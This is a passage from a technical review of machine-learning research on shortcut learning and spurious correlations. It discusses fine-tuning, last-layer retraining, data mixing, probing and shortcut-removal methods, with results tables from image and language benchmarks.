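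Unlike in Waterbirds, the box in this design is sometimes missing during training but never wrong, so there are no minority groups. The network can learn to follow the box when there is one and look at the object otherwise. Fine-tuning on images without boxes trains it to use the object but includes no examples in which following the box gives the wrong answer.

### Reading one row of the results

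The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, when 60% of the original training images had a box. The medium learning rate is 0.01 and the small one is 0.001. Connectivity-based fine-tuning is the paper's own method.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Only the box informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
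| Last layer retrained | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer retrained, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| Training from scratch on the 2,500 images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

After medium-rate fine-tuning, accuracy on clean images is 75.7%, compared with 47.5% from training on the same 2,500 images alone. The network has learned to recognise objects, but testing only on clean images would not show that it seldom uses this ability when a box is present. Adding a box in a random position lowers accuracy by 52 points.

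If the network follows the box on a fraction q of images and otherwise classifies the object with its usual 75.7% accuracy, its accuracy with random boxes should be about 10q + 75.7(1 − q) per cent, because a randomly placed box is right about one time in ten. Setting this equal to the measured 23.6% gives a rough estimate of q = 0.79. With that value, the network should score about 81% when only the box is informative, close to the measured 83.4%. The same calculation gives q = 0.57 for last-layer retraining, so retraining only the last layer leaves less reliance on the box than fine-tuning the whole network at a modest learning rate, but still a lot. The table has no row for the network before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much reliance either method removed.

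Oddly, fine-tuning at the medium learning rate left less reliance on boxes when more of the original images had them. With boxes on 90% of those images, accuracy was 67.2% without a box, 49.6% with a random box and 46.6% when only the box was informative. This is likely because the network had learned less about objects before fine-tuning and made more errors on the clean images, so fine-tuning changed it more. At the small learning rate the effect disappeared, and accuracy was still 90.7% when only the box was informative.

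### Why a new last layer still uses the box

Lubana and colleagues replaced the last layer with a randomly initialised one and trained it for 100 epochs. This removed the old weights on the box, so the lack of gradient from an absent cue cannot by itself explain why the new layer uses the box. More likely, the frozen features mix the box with the object. Either one predicted the label during the original training, so a feature that signals "aeroplane" may respond both to aeroplanes and to a box in the aeroplane position.

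Take an invented example with two features, h₁ = c + 2s and h₂ = c + 0.5s, where c is the evidence from the object and s the evidence from the box. On images without boxes, s = 0 and the two features are identical. A new last layer has no reason to prefer either, and gradient descent from small weights gives them about equal weight:

0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ = c + 1.25s

When the box returns, it counts for more than the object, although the new layer has never seen one. Decorrelated images would distinguish the two features, and the layer could learn to cancel the box:

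−⅓h₁ + 4/3h₂ = c

This solution exists only because the features mix box and object in different proportions. It also requires weights about twice as large as those in the equal split, so a strong penalty on the weights or a short training run could leave some of the box's influence. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

### Linear mode connectivity

Lubana and colleagues explain the failure of ordinary fine-tuning through the shape of the loss. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and move in a straight line from one to the other:

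θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

The networks are *linearly mode connected* if the loss along this line never rises above a straight interpolation between the losses at its ends. If it does, there is a *barrier*. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions, so the team first reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible.

They call two networks *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same changes in the input. A network is invariant to a property, such as the position of the box, if randomising that property does not raise its loss. They conjecture that if no reordering of neurons can remove the barrier between two networks, the networks use different mechanisms.

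Fine-tuning that creates no barrier can be assumed to leave the mechanisms alone only if networks with different mechanisms always have a barrier between them. The paper's theorem proves this only for networks with one hidden layer and two predictive features that differ in complexity. It doesn't hold in general, because the cross-entropy loss is convex in the last layer's weights, so no barrier can separate two networks that differ only in that layer, however differently they treat the shortcut. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions but regard them as mainly theoretical.

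The experiments with ResNet-18 and VGG-13, an older convolutional network, do follow the pattern. After fine-tuning on box-free images at small or medium learning rates, the networks usually remained connected to their originals and responded to the boxes much as before. In the two exceptions, a barrier appeared and the network's behaviour changed.

- *Large learning rates* made the networks largely ignore the box. With only 2,500 images, however, accuracy on clean images was often poor, because such large steps discard most of what the network had learned before.
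- *Perfect correlation* in the original data, with a correct box on every image, meant that the network had learned nothing useful about objects. It had no rule to fall back on when the box disappeared, so even a small learning rate changed its mechanism.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If ordinary fine-tuning stays too close to the original solution, a method could deliberately push the network over a barrier. Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) minimises the sum of three terms:

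L = L_CE + L_B + (1/K) · L_I

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the 2,500 clean images, which keeps the network accurate without the box.

To compute the barrier term, L_B, the method picks a random point at each step on the line between the current and original weights and computes the loss there on images *with* boxes. L_B is the distance between that loss and 1, so minimising it raises a barrier of limited height. Without a target value, the method could increase the loss indefinitely.

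The invariance term, L_I, compares images with and without boxes. For each of the K classes, it averages the features just below the last layer separately for the two groups, then sums the squared distances between these averages across classes. A barrier only makes the new network different from the old one, while L_I trains the network toward features that don't depend on the box.

The result on CIFAR-10 is close to ideal. Accuracy is 74.1% without a box, 73.4% with a random box, and 8.75%, about chance, when only the box is informative. Clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower than with medium-rate fine-tuning. Accuracy with a correct box falls from 98.4% to 71.5%, but this drop is expected if the network ignores the box.

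A larger drawback is that CBFT needs the original images with boxes, separated from those without. The other methods in the table fine-tune only on the clean images, so the table doesn't compare methods given the same data. CBFT was also less successful on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together encode one of 100 classes. With boxes on 90% of the original images, it still scored 46.0% from the box alone, compared with 28.5% on images without a box.

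In ablations, the two extra terms mattered to different degrees on different datasets. On CIFAR-10 with 60% boxes, either term alone brought accuracy with random boxes to about 69%, though without the barrier term a correct box still raised accuracy to 93%. On CIFAR-100 with 70% boxes, removing the barrier term left the network almost entirely dependent on the box, with 88.9% accuracy when only the box was informative.

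The paper also tests a version of Dominoes that attaches a clothing picture to each CIFAR-10 photograph. With the cue on 80% of the original images and no invariance term, accuracy fell from 71.3% without the clothing to 20.1% with the matching item. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use the matching item as evidence against the correct class. However, a random item lowered accuracy almost as much, to 22.2%, so any added picture may have disrupted the network. Attaching a picture also lowered the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on photographs without clothing, from 48.5% to 31%.

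### Cue-free and decorrelated data compared

The main limitation of these experiments is that the fine-tuning images never contain the box. Lubana and colleagues describe last-layer retraining as a method that uses data without the shortcut, but the balanced sets in deep feature reweighting (DFR) do contain it. The experiments therefore don't test DFR as Kirichenko and colleagues used it, or show whether fine-tuning on 2,500 images with randomly placed boxes would have stopped the networks from relying on the shortcut.

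Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, compared fine-tuning on cue-free data with fine-tuning on decorrelated data. They trained a ResNet-18 to put tigers and tulips in one class and leopards and tractors in the other, then fine-tuned it to tell tigers from leopards. The cue-free images showed only the animals. In the decorrelated sets, half a tulip photograph replaced the right half of some images of each animal.

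After 400 epochs on animals alone, the network still assigned about 80% of tulip photographs to their old class. With half-tulips in both classes, that figure fell to chance, and faster when more images contained them. Accuracy on tractors, which were in neither version, stayed relatively high, so the network was not just forgetting everything it had learned. Swapping the tulips and tractors gave the same pattern. The tulip was a category the network had been right to learn, not a shortcut, but the experiment isolates the effect of presenting a cue that carries no information about the label.

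#### A planted bias in ImageNet

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, vary both the fine-tuning data and which layers they train. They add a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, train a ResNet-18 on the result and adapt it to new tasks, such as classifying flowers or cars. They then add the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and measure how often it gets them wrong. Since a square might confuse any network, they compare this rate with the rate for networks pretrained without squares.

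| Layers trained on the new task | No squares in the new data | Squares spread evenly over the new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Sensitivity persists | Sensitivity persists in part |
| All layers | Sensitivity persists, but is weaker | Sensitivity removed |

Correcting the bias required both decorrelated data and trainable features. Last-layer retraining on decorrelated data failed to correct it, which is consistent with DFR's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA because those gains are in worst-group accuracy. As in the two-feature example, worst-group accuracy can rise well before the shortcut's weight reaches zero.

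Planting the square in more of the original dog images made the original network more sensitive to it, but the share of that sensitivity that survived fine-tuning showed no clear trend. When Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all layers on CIFAR-10 images without squares, every other architecture they tried was more robust than ResNet-18. Lubana and colleagues' table also uses ResNet-18, so cue-free fine-tuning of the whole network may work better on other architectures than that table suggests.

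The problem also occurs with cues that networks learn from ImageNet itself. ImageNet includes the classes "tennis ball" and "chain-link fence", and networks trained on it associate those labels with yellow circles and chain-like patterns. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and overlaid the patterns on its test images. The predictions shifted heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes, whether they had fine-tuned only the last layer or the whole network. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were unaffected. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, twenty times as many as in the box experiment, so fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in use even when the cue-free dataset is large.

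#### Does training all the layers always suffice?

Full fine-tuning on decorrelated data can leave a network relying on a spurious feature, although the yellow-square experiment suggests that it solves the problem. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 CelebA images in which 80% of the old faces were male and 80% of the young ones female. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 new images, with 2,500 from each combination of age and gender. Even when they fine-tuned all the layers, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one originally trained on balanced data. They measured this sensitivity as the difference in accuracy between men and women, because they could not change a person's gender and keep the rest of the photograph the same.

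Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify gender, fine-tuned all its layers on 1,024 CelebA images to detect other attributes, and compared it with control networks pretrained on hats, fringes or chubbiness. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the network reports an attribute that is absent. For seven of the 11 attributes, pretraining on gender led to no more bias than pretraining on the controls. It led to more bias for the other four, but the paper shows learning curves for two of these, and in both the extra bias disappeared with more fine-tuning data, at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

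They also changed the correlation between gender and bags under the eyes in the data used to fine-tune MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. Initially, women made up half of the fine-tuning set but only 20% of the people in it with bags under their eyes. With no correlation, that share would have been 50%.

| Women among people with the attribute | How the share changed | AUC | Difference in false positive rate |
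|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | New images | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | New images | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 30% | Example weights | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | Example weights | 0.86 | −0.17 |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen face with the attribute a higher score than one without it. Small changes in the data removed most of the bias, and adding new images worked better than weighting the existing ones. But the network also learns the correlation from the fine-tuning set when the share of women is 20%, so raising that share removes a source of new bias as well as counteracting any bias left from pretraining. The convergence between gender-pretrained and control networks is better evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite an old bias.

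Wang and Russakovsky attribute Salman and colleagues' different conclusion to frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment but not the balanced CelebA experiment, which trained all the layers on more than twice as many images as the bags-under-the-eyes task needed. The two studies also used different networks, tasks and measures of bias, and neither tested which difference explains why their conclusions differ.

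### Making decorrelated data by mixing

Decorrelated data are often scarce, and sometimes the shortcut occurs in only one class. In ImageNet, for example, flames often appear with lighters but seldom with anything else, so there may be no flame images of the other classes from which to build a balanced set. Xue and colleagues therefore make new examples by averaging. Their method, DISPEL, replaces an example x, with probability α, by

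(1 − s)x + s·x′

Here x′ comes from a small set chosen for the shortcut, and s controls how much of x′ to mix in. If the shortcut occurs in every class, x′ comes from a group-balanced set and has the same label as x. If the shortcut occurs only with lighters, the method mixes pictures of lighters with flames into images from all the classes and keeps those images' original labels. The method can average either the images or the features that reach the last layer.

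Mixing helped most when balanced data were scarce. With ten validation examples per group, worst-group accuracy rose from 81.8% with DFR to 89.4% with mixing on Waterbirds, and from 72.0% to 86.6% on CelebA. With the largest available balanced sets, the gains were only about one point. In a version of CivilComments where no non-toxic comments mentioned Black people, DFR reached 18.2% and mixing reached 62.8%, because mixing introduced mentions of that identity into the non-toxic class.

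Xue and colleagues also offer a proof that mixing drives a linear model's weight on the shortcut to zero, but the proof inverts a matrix that has no inverse, because the third row is a multiple of the first. In the case they analyse, every example receives the cue at the same strength, so the cue is indistinguishable from the model's constant term, and gradient descent would end at a weight that depends on where it started. The cue has to vary across the fine-tuning data before the model can learn that it is uninformative, and mixing does make it vary when α is below 1.

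Their ImageNet experiment fine-tunes a whole ResNet-50 that had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The shortcuts considered are flames, for recognising lighters, and collars, for recognising Rhodesian ridgeback dogs. For lighters, the unmixed fine-tuning set excludes images that probably contain flames. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the gaps are differences between the paper's figures.

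| Network | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Gap | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 27.4 | 70.2 | 42.8 |
| Unmixed data | 26.4 | 43.6 | 17.2 | 23.5 | 66.8 | 43.3 |
| DFR | 23.3 | 45.1 | 21.8 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 8.3 |
| DISPEL | 30.3 | 61.2 | 30.9 | 38.2 | 72.0 | 33.8 |

DISPEL has the best worst-group accuracy for both classes, the measure Xue and colleagues set out to improve. But it leaves a wider gap between groups than DFR does for both, and a wider gap than the cue-free data does for lighters. These gaps are only a rough guide to reliance on the cue, since lighters without flames may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Pasting a flame into the same photograph and counting how often the prediction changes, as Salman and colleagues did with their squares, would show whether DISPEL reduced the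 network's use of flames or mainly made it better at recognising lighters.

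## Measurements inside the network: whether the shortcut is still encoded

A network that stops following a shortcut may have lost the information about it, or may still compute that information but give it less weight. Worst-group accuracy and tests on counterfactual images cannot distinguish these cases because they measure only the network's output. If the network still computes the information, it may return to the shortcut during later training faster than it first learned it.

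### What each measurement can show

Researchers have used four main techniques to look inside networks. A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can predict the shortcut from a layer's features. Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero, and the change in the predictions shows how much the network depended on them. Layer swapping combines layers trained on correlated data with layers trained on decorrelated data to measure how much of the error comes from each. Weight decomposition splits the weight changes from fine-tuning into components, so that researchers can remove some and retest the network.

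A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the two-feature example, retraining on decorrelated data brings the weight on s to zero, but a probe on the same two inputs would still recover s perfectly. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can also encode linguistic properties that the main task doesn't need. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the language model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

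A failed probe is weak evidence too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes probes that did not train reliably and warns against concluding that the information was absent. A penalised probe could also miss a shortcut in directions along which the features vary little. Holstege and colleagues found that a linear probe uses these directions more after whitening.

Zero is also not always the right baseline for a probe's accuracy. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget one class of its training data. A probe identified that class 98.2% of the time in the original network and still identified it easily after most of the unlearning methods. The most successful method, SCRUB, lowered this to 46.0%, close to the figure for a network retrained without the class. A probe's accuracy on a shortcut should therefore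 be compared with its accuracy on a network trained only on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

### A corrected network can encode the shortcut more strongly

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that debiasing BERT made shortcuts easier to decode from its internal representations. One of the shortcuts tested was word overlap. When every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the first usually, but not always, entails the second.

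One of their corrections trains a weak model to capture the shortcut, then multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the weak model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with p_b = 0.5 gets 0.25. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs whose words overlap completely. The last column below gives accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the first sentence does not entail the second.

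| Network | Probe accuracy for overlap | HANS, no entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 77.4% | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the correction | 93.0% | 74.0% |

Probe accuracy can depend on how much the probe memorises, so Mendelson and Belinkov also measured how many bits it takes to send the overlap labels to someone who has the network's features. Having the features reduced the number of bits by a factor of 3.2 after standard fine-tuning and 4.9 for the corrected network. This is only indirect evidence about decorrelated data, because the correction reweighted the examples rather than changing them.

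Joshi, Pan and He (2022) offer an explanation in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They distinguish a feature's *probability of necessity*, the chance that the label would change if the feature changed, from its *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Word overlap is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence lowers the overlap and breaks the entailment. Two exclamation marks, which they added mostly to sentence pairs labeled "neutral", are neither necessary nor sufficient for that label.

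They then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, on data in which the feature was independent of the label, and erased the feature from the network's representations. Erasing word overlap hurt performance on the task, while erasing the exclamation marks did not. A network that still encodes overlap after training on decorrelated data may therefore be doing the task properly. Zero reliance is a sensible goal for the backgrounds in Waterbirds and for planted boxes, but not for word overlap or negation.

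### Which features a new last layer keeps

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked at what DFR does with individual features. They used a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. In the ISIC training set, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group of malignant images with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

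| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under standard training, and they report that its accuracy on ISIC rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign images without a patch became the worst group.

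The new last layer has a weight of exactly zero for 65% of the features on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC, which leaves about 720 and 80 of the 2,048 in use. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that DFR discards many irrelevant features. However, a zero weight doesn't show that a feature is spurious, because DFR's L1 penalty would produce many zeros anyway with only 240 balanced ISIC images, and it often keeps just one of several features that carry the same information.

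They also drew *class activation maps*, which show where in an image the evidence for a class comes from. If aⱼ(p) is the activation of feature j at position p and wⱼ is its weight in the last layer, the map is

M(p) = Σ wⱼaⱼ(p)

The network's score is the average of M over all positions, plus a constant. After DFR, the maps of some benign images still had high values at the patch, though the lesion contributed more than before. Some individual features responded only to lesions, while others responded to patches, skin or image edges, and DFR had switched off features of this second kind. One mixed feature responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and DFR kept some features like it. Le and colleagues conclude that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

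Kirichenko and colleagues have a reasonable defence of DFR. They claimed that it improves worst-group accuracy, which did rise, not that it removes every trace of the shortcut. If a patch still pushed the retrained network towards a benign classification, malignant lesions with patches should be harder to classify than those without, but they are 13 points easier. Keeping mixed features also doesn't prove reliance, because a last layer can use two of them with opposite signs to cancel the shortcut, as in the invented example with the planted box. The image-level maps add up all the features, so they should reflect any cancellation, but only a few have been published, all from benign images with patches.

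The ISIC data cannot settle the dispute. In both the validation and test sets, every patch on a malignant image is pasted and every patch on a benign image is real. The new last layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would explain why accuracy after DFR is higher on images with patches in both classes. Standard training also showed little sign of the expected shortcut, since accuracy on malignant images was about 65% with or without a patch. Benign images outnumber malignant ones by 7.5 to one in training, so much of DFR's gain may come from a shifted decision threshold. Accuracy on benign images without patches fell by 17 points, which is consistent with this explanation. The yellow-square experiment by Salman and colleagues is better evidence for Le's conclusion, because it measured sensitivity to the cue directly, and some remained after last-layer retraining.

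### Swapping layers between correlated and decorrelated training

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) separates two ways correlated data can damage a network. The network's features may encode the shortcut in a form that makes later layers more likely to use it, or they may lose the core feature. To measure both, the researchers divide a network into six blocks and train some on correlated data and the rest on decorrelated data. They train the blocks simultaneously so that each can adapt to the layers around it.

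The experiments tested VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on three shortcuts: a watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. The table shows error rates on decorrelated test data for ResNet-18 networks that started from ImageNet weights, with the shortcut planted in 127 of every 128 correlated training images. The two middle rows are approximate values derived from percentages in the paper.

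| Data for the features | Data for the last layer | CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated | Decorrelated | 4.3% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Decorrelated | Correlated | 4.3% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Correlated | Decorrelated | 9.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| Correlated | Correlated | 25.3% | 18.2% | 19.4% |

Training the last layer on decorrelated data eliminated 67% to 80% of the extra error on Waterbirds, depending on the architecture. This agrees with the large gains from DFR, although here the last layer had a full-sized decorrelated training set rather than a few hundred images.

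More surprisingly, in the second row, a last layer trained on correlated data hardly used the shortcut when the features came from decorrelated training. So the features strongly influence whether a classifier picks up the shortcut. A network that keeps its old features after a correction could therefore start using the shortcut again if someone later fits a new last layer to correlated data.

Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the remaining error in the third row to forgotten core features. That is possible, but the test measures only errors, not their causes, and some of them may come from a shortcut that the new last layer still uses.

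No single block accounted for the whole effect. The location of the shortcut also varied. In DeiT-Ti, the first three blocks accounted for 81% of the encoding of the watermark but only 16% of that of gender. Dataset and architecture explained most of this variation (87.0% according to the paper's introduction, 83.8% according to its results). A rule such as "retrain only the early layers" is therefore unlikely to work for shortcuts in general.

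### Old abilities beneath a small change

Training all the layers could in principle delete the shortcut from the features. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, give reasons to doubt that it usually does. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known rules. In the main experiment, a network learns to count the letters a, b and c in a string, with a marker at the start that specifies which letter to count. In the most lopsided version, 99.9% of these examples ask for a and only 0.1% for b. Fine-tuning then trains the network to count b, on data in which some or all strings contain exactly one more b than a. On those strings, the network can get the right answer without counting b:

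count(b) = count(a) + 1

The researchers then searched for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the old task. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons made the network better at counting a's and worse at counting b's. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's. Fine-tuning had apparently left the old ability in place and added a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues call a *wrapper*.

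They also measured how fast an old behaviour returns by fine-tuning the networks on b for 10,000 steps, then training them to count a again. Networks whose original training often included counting b relearned to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those from the lopsided version took about 3,000. A comparison network that had first learned to count b and then a needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate.

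In this experiment, the spurious correlation was in the *fine-tuning* data, whereas a correction would use data without it. The old ability remained useful because the network needed the number of a's to calculate its new answer. A shortcut doesn't help on decorrelated data, so training is more likely to weaken it. The closest comparison to a correction is a variant whose fine-tuning data lacked the correlation. For this variant, Jain and colleagues used transformers with a hand-written counting program built into their weights and looked at which letters the networks attended to. The attention pattern changed only when the data lacked the correlation and the learning rate was large enough.

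An experiment with children's stories is closer to a correction because it aimed to remove a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned small language models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this second stage, one of these models put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the other. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept something useful for writing twists, even though this didn't show in its output at the start.

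For shortcuts, the relevant finding is that fine-tuning can change a behaviour without deleting the computation behind it, especially at small learning rates. This fits the planted-box experiments, in which networks fine-tuned at small or medium learning rates usually stayed connected to their originals by a path of low loss. How much of the shortcut computation survives decorrelated fine-tuning is a separate question. The same relearning test could answer it by training a corrected network on correlated data again and comparing how quickly it learns the shortcut with how quickly a network that had never learned it does.

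### Removing the shortcut directly

If a network keeps its old computations, researchers can try to find and remove the shortcut. Three recent methods do this at different points, and their controls help show how separable the shortcut is from the rest of the network.

#### Switching off neurons

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for neurons that are more active when the network is wrong. For each neuron i and class y, they compute

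δᵢ = median activation on misclassified examples − median activation on correctly classified examples

The method zeroes every neuron whose δᵢ is positive for at least one class, then retrains the last layer on class-balanced data. It needs no group labels. The version below identifies these neurons on validation data and retrains the layer on the original training data, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text.

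| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining only | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| With neurons switched off | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |

Switching off neurons made a large difference on three benchmarks and almost none on CivilComments. Also using half the validation data for retraining gave results of 92.5%, 87.3%, 72.5% and 82.7%, about as good as DFR or slightly better.

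On CelebA, multiplying the chosen neurons' activations by 0.2 instead of 0 did not help: worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, slightly below the 73.0% without suppression. A likely reason is that the new last layer can cancel the 0.2 factor by making the weights on those neurons five times as large, but it can't recover a feature that is always zero.

Even switching neurons off completely may leave much of the shortcut in other neurons. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a similar method on 512-dimensional image embeddings. Replacing the 100 dimensions most associated with race, gender or age lowered a probe's accuracy for that attribute by less than one point. NeuronTune's own theory doesn't predict erasure either, because in its linear model retraining moves the weight on the core component closer to the ideal value but leaves the weight on the spurious component unchanged.

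#### Separating mixed features

Setting a neuron to zero removes useful information when the neuron encodes both the shortcut and the core feature. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) first try to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites the features as a longer list in which most entries are close to zero, then reconstructs the original features from that list. The researchers calculate how strongly each entry correlates with the presence of the shortcut, set the top 1% to zero and pass the reconstructed features to the unchanged last layer.

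With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, worst-group accuracy changed as follows.

| Network and data | Original | DFR | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% |

The method also worked with 50 images from one class, 25 with the shortcut and 25 without. With these images, ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on ISIC and 81.8% on Waterbirds. Using a single class ensures that an entry's correlation with the shortcut isn't a side effect of its correlation with the label.

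The advantage over DFR is less certain than it looks. It largely disappeared for ResNet-50 with 200 labels per group, and DFR was better with AlexNet on Waterbirds throughout. The DFR baseline on ISIC also seems fragile, since it reached only 30.3% with 50 images per group, while Le and colleagues got 77.7% with 60 on their version of the data. Ahsan and colleagues don't report a control that switches off a random 1% of the entries, which would matter here because accuracy stayed about level until they had switched off more than 70%.

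#### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, remove part of what fine-tuning added. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the difference as a sum of simple components in order of size:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

They kept only the largest components and added them back to the original weights, with no further training. They fine-tuned each of three models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CivilComments, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and a paraphrase dataset. The fine-tuning data contained the shortcut, as in the letter-counting experiment.

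In all 12 combinations, keeping only 5% to 20% of the components reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The abstract claims a gap up to five times smaller on CivilComments, but the largest reduction within the two-point limit, 68%, makes it about three times smaller. The paper describes the method as label-free, but choosing the best number of components required group labels to measure the gap.

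Several controls on CivilComments suggest the order of the components matters. Keeping the smallest components reduced accuracy faster than it closed the gap, and keeping random ones gave results in between. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update to a few components from the start of training, did not reproduce the benefit at ranks from 16 to 256.

A simpler explanation is that truncation moves the model partway back to its original weights, which did not yet contain the shortcut. In one test, the researchers added a marker to every negative film review in the training data, so the marker predicted the label perfectly. Truncation then raised accuracy on balanced data from 51% to 87% and nearly closed the gap, but only by returning the model almost to its original state, which had 88% accuracy. On the other datasets, the gap narrowed while accuracy stayed level, so truncation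 seems to have acted more selectively there. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't say how much of each reduction in the gap comes from removing the shortcut and how much from moving back toward the original weights. In either case, truncation can't remove a shortcut that the model had before fine-tuning.

### Erasure or a lower weight

Last-layer retraining leaves the features unchanged, so it can only lower the shortcut's weight in the output. As in the invented example with the planted box, lowering that weight requires decorrelated data and features that mix the shortcut and the core feature in different proportions.

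Training all the layers on decorrelated data can change the features too, and in the yellow-square experiment it removed the network's sensitivity to the square. That experiment measured whether the network used the square, so the features may still have encoded it. Jain's experiments suggest that old computations are most likely to survive when the learning rate is small and the new task can still use them. Fine-tuning is most likely to erase the shortcut when the learning rate is large and the data make the shortcut useless. With little data, however, a large learning rate can also destroy the core features, as it did in the box experiments.

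## Language experiments: fine-tuning on challenge and counterfactual examples

Language researchers can often write decorrelated data instead of finding it. A script can append a misleading phrase to thousands of sentences, and a person can edit a review to change its verdict while keeping its subject. But every way of writing counterexamples leaves patterns in the new data, and a network can learn those patterns as new shortcuts.

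### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A *challenge set* is a test set designed to defeat models that rely on a particular shortcut. A low score is hard to interpret because the training data may have contained too few examples that contradict the shortcut, or models of that kind may be unable to learn the right rule.

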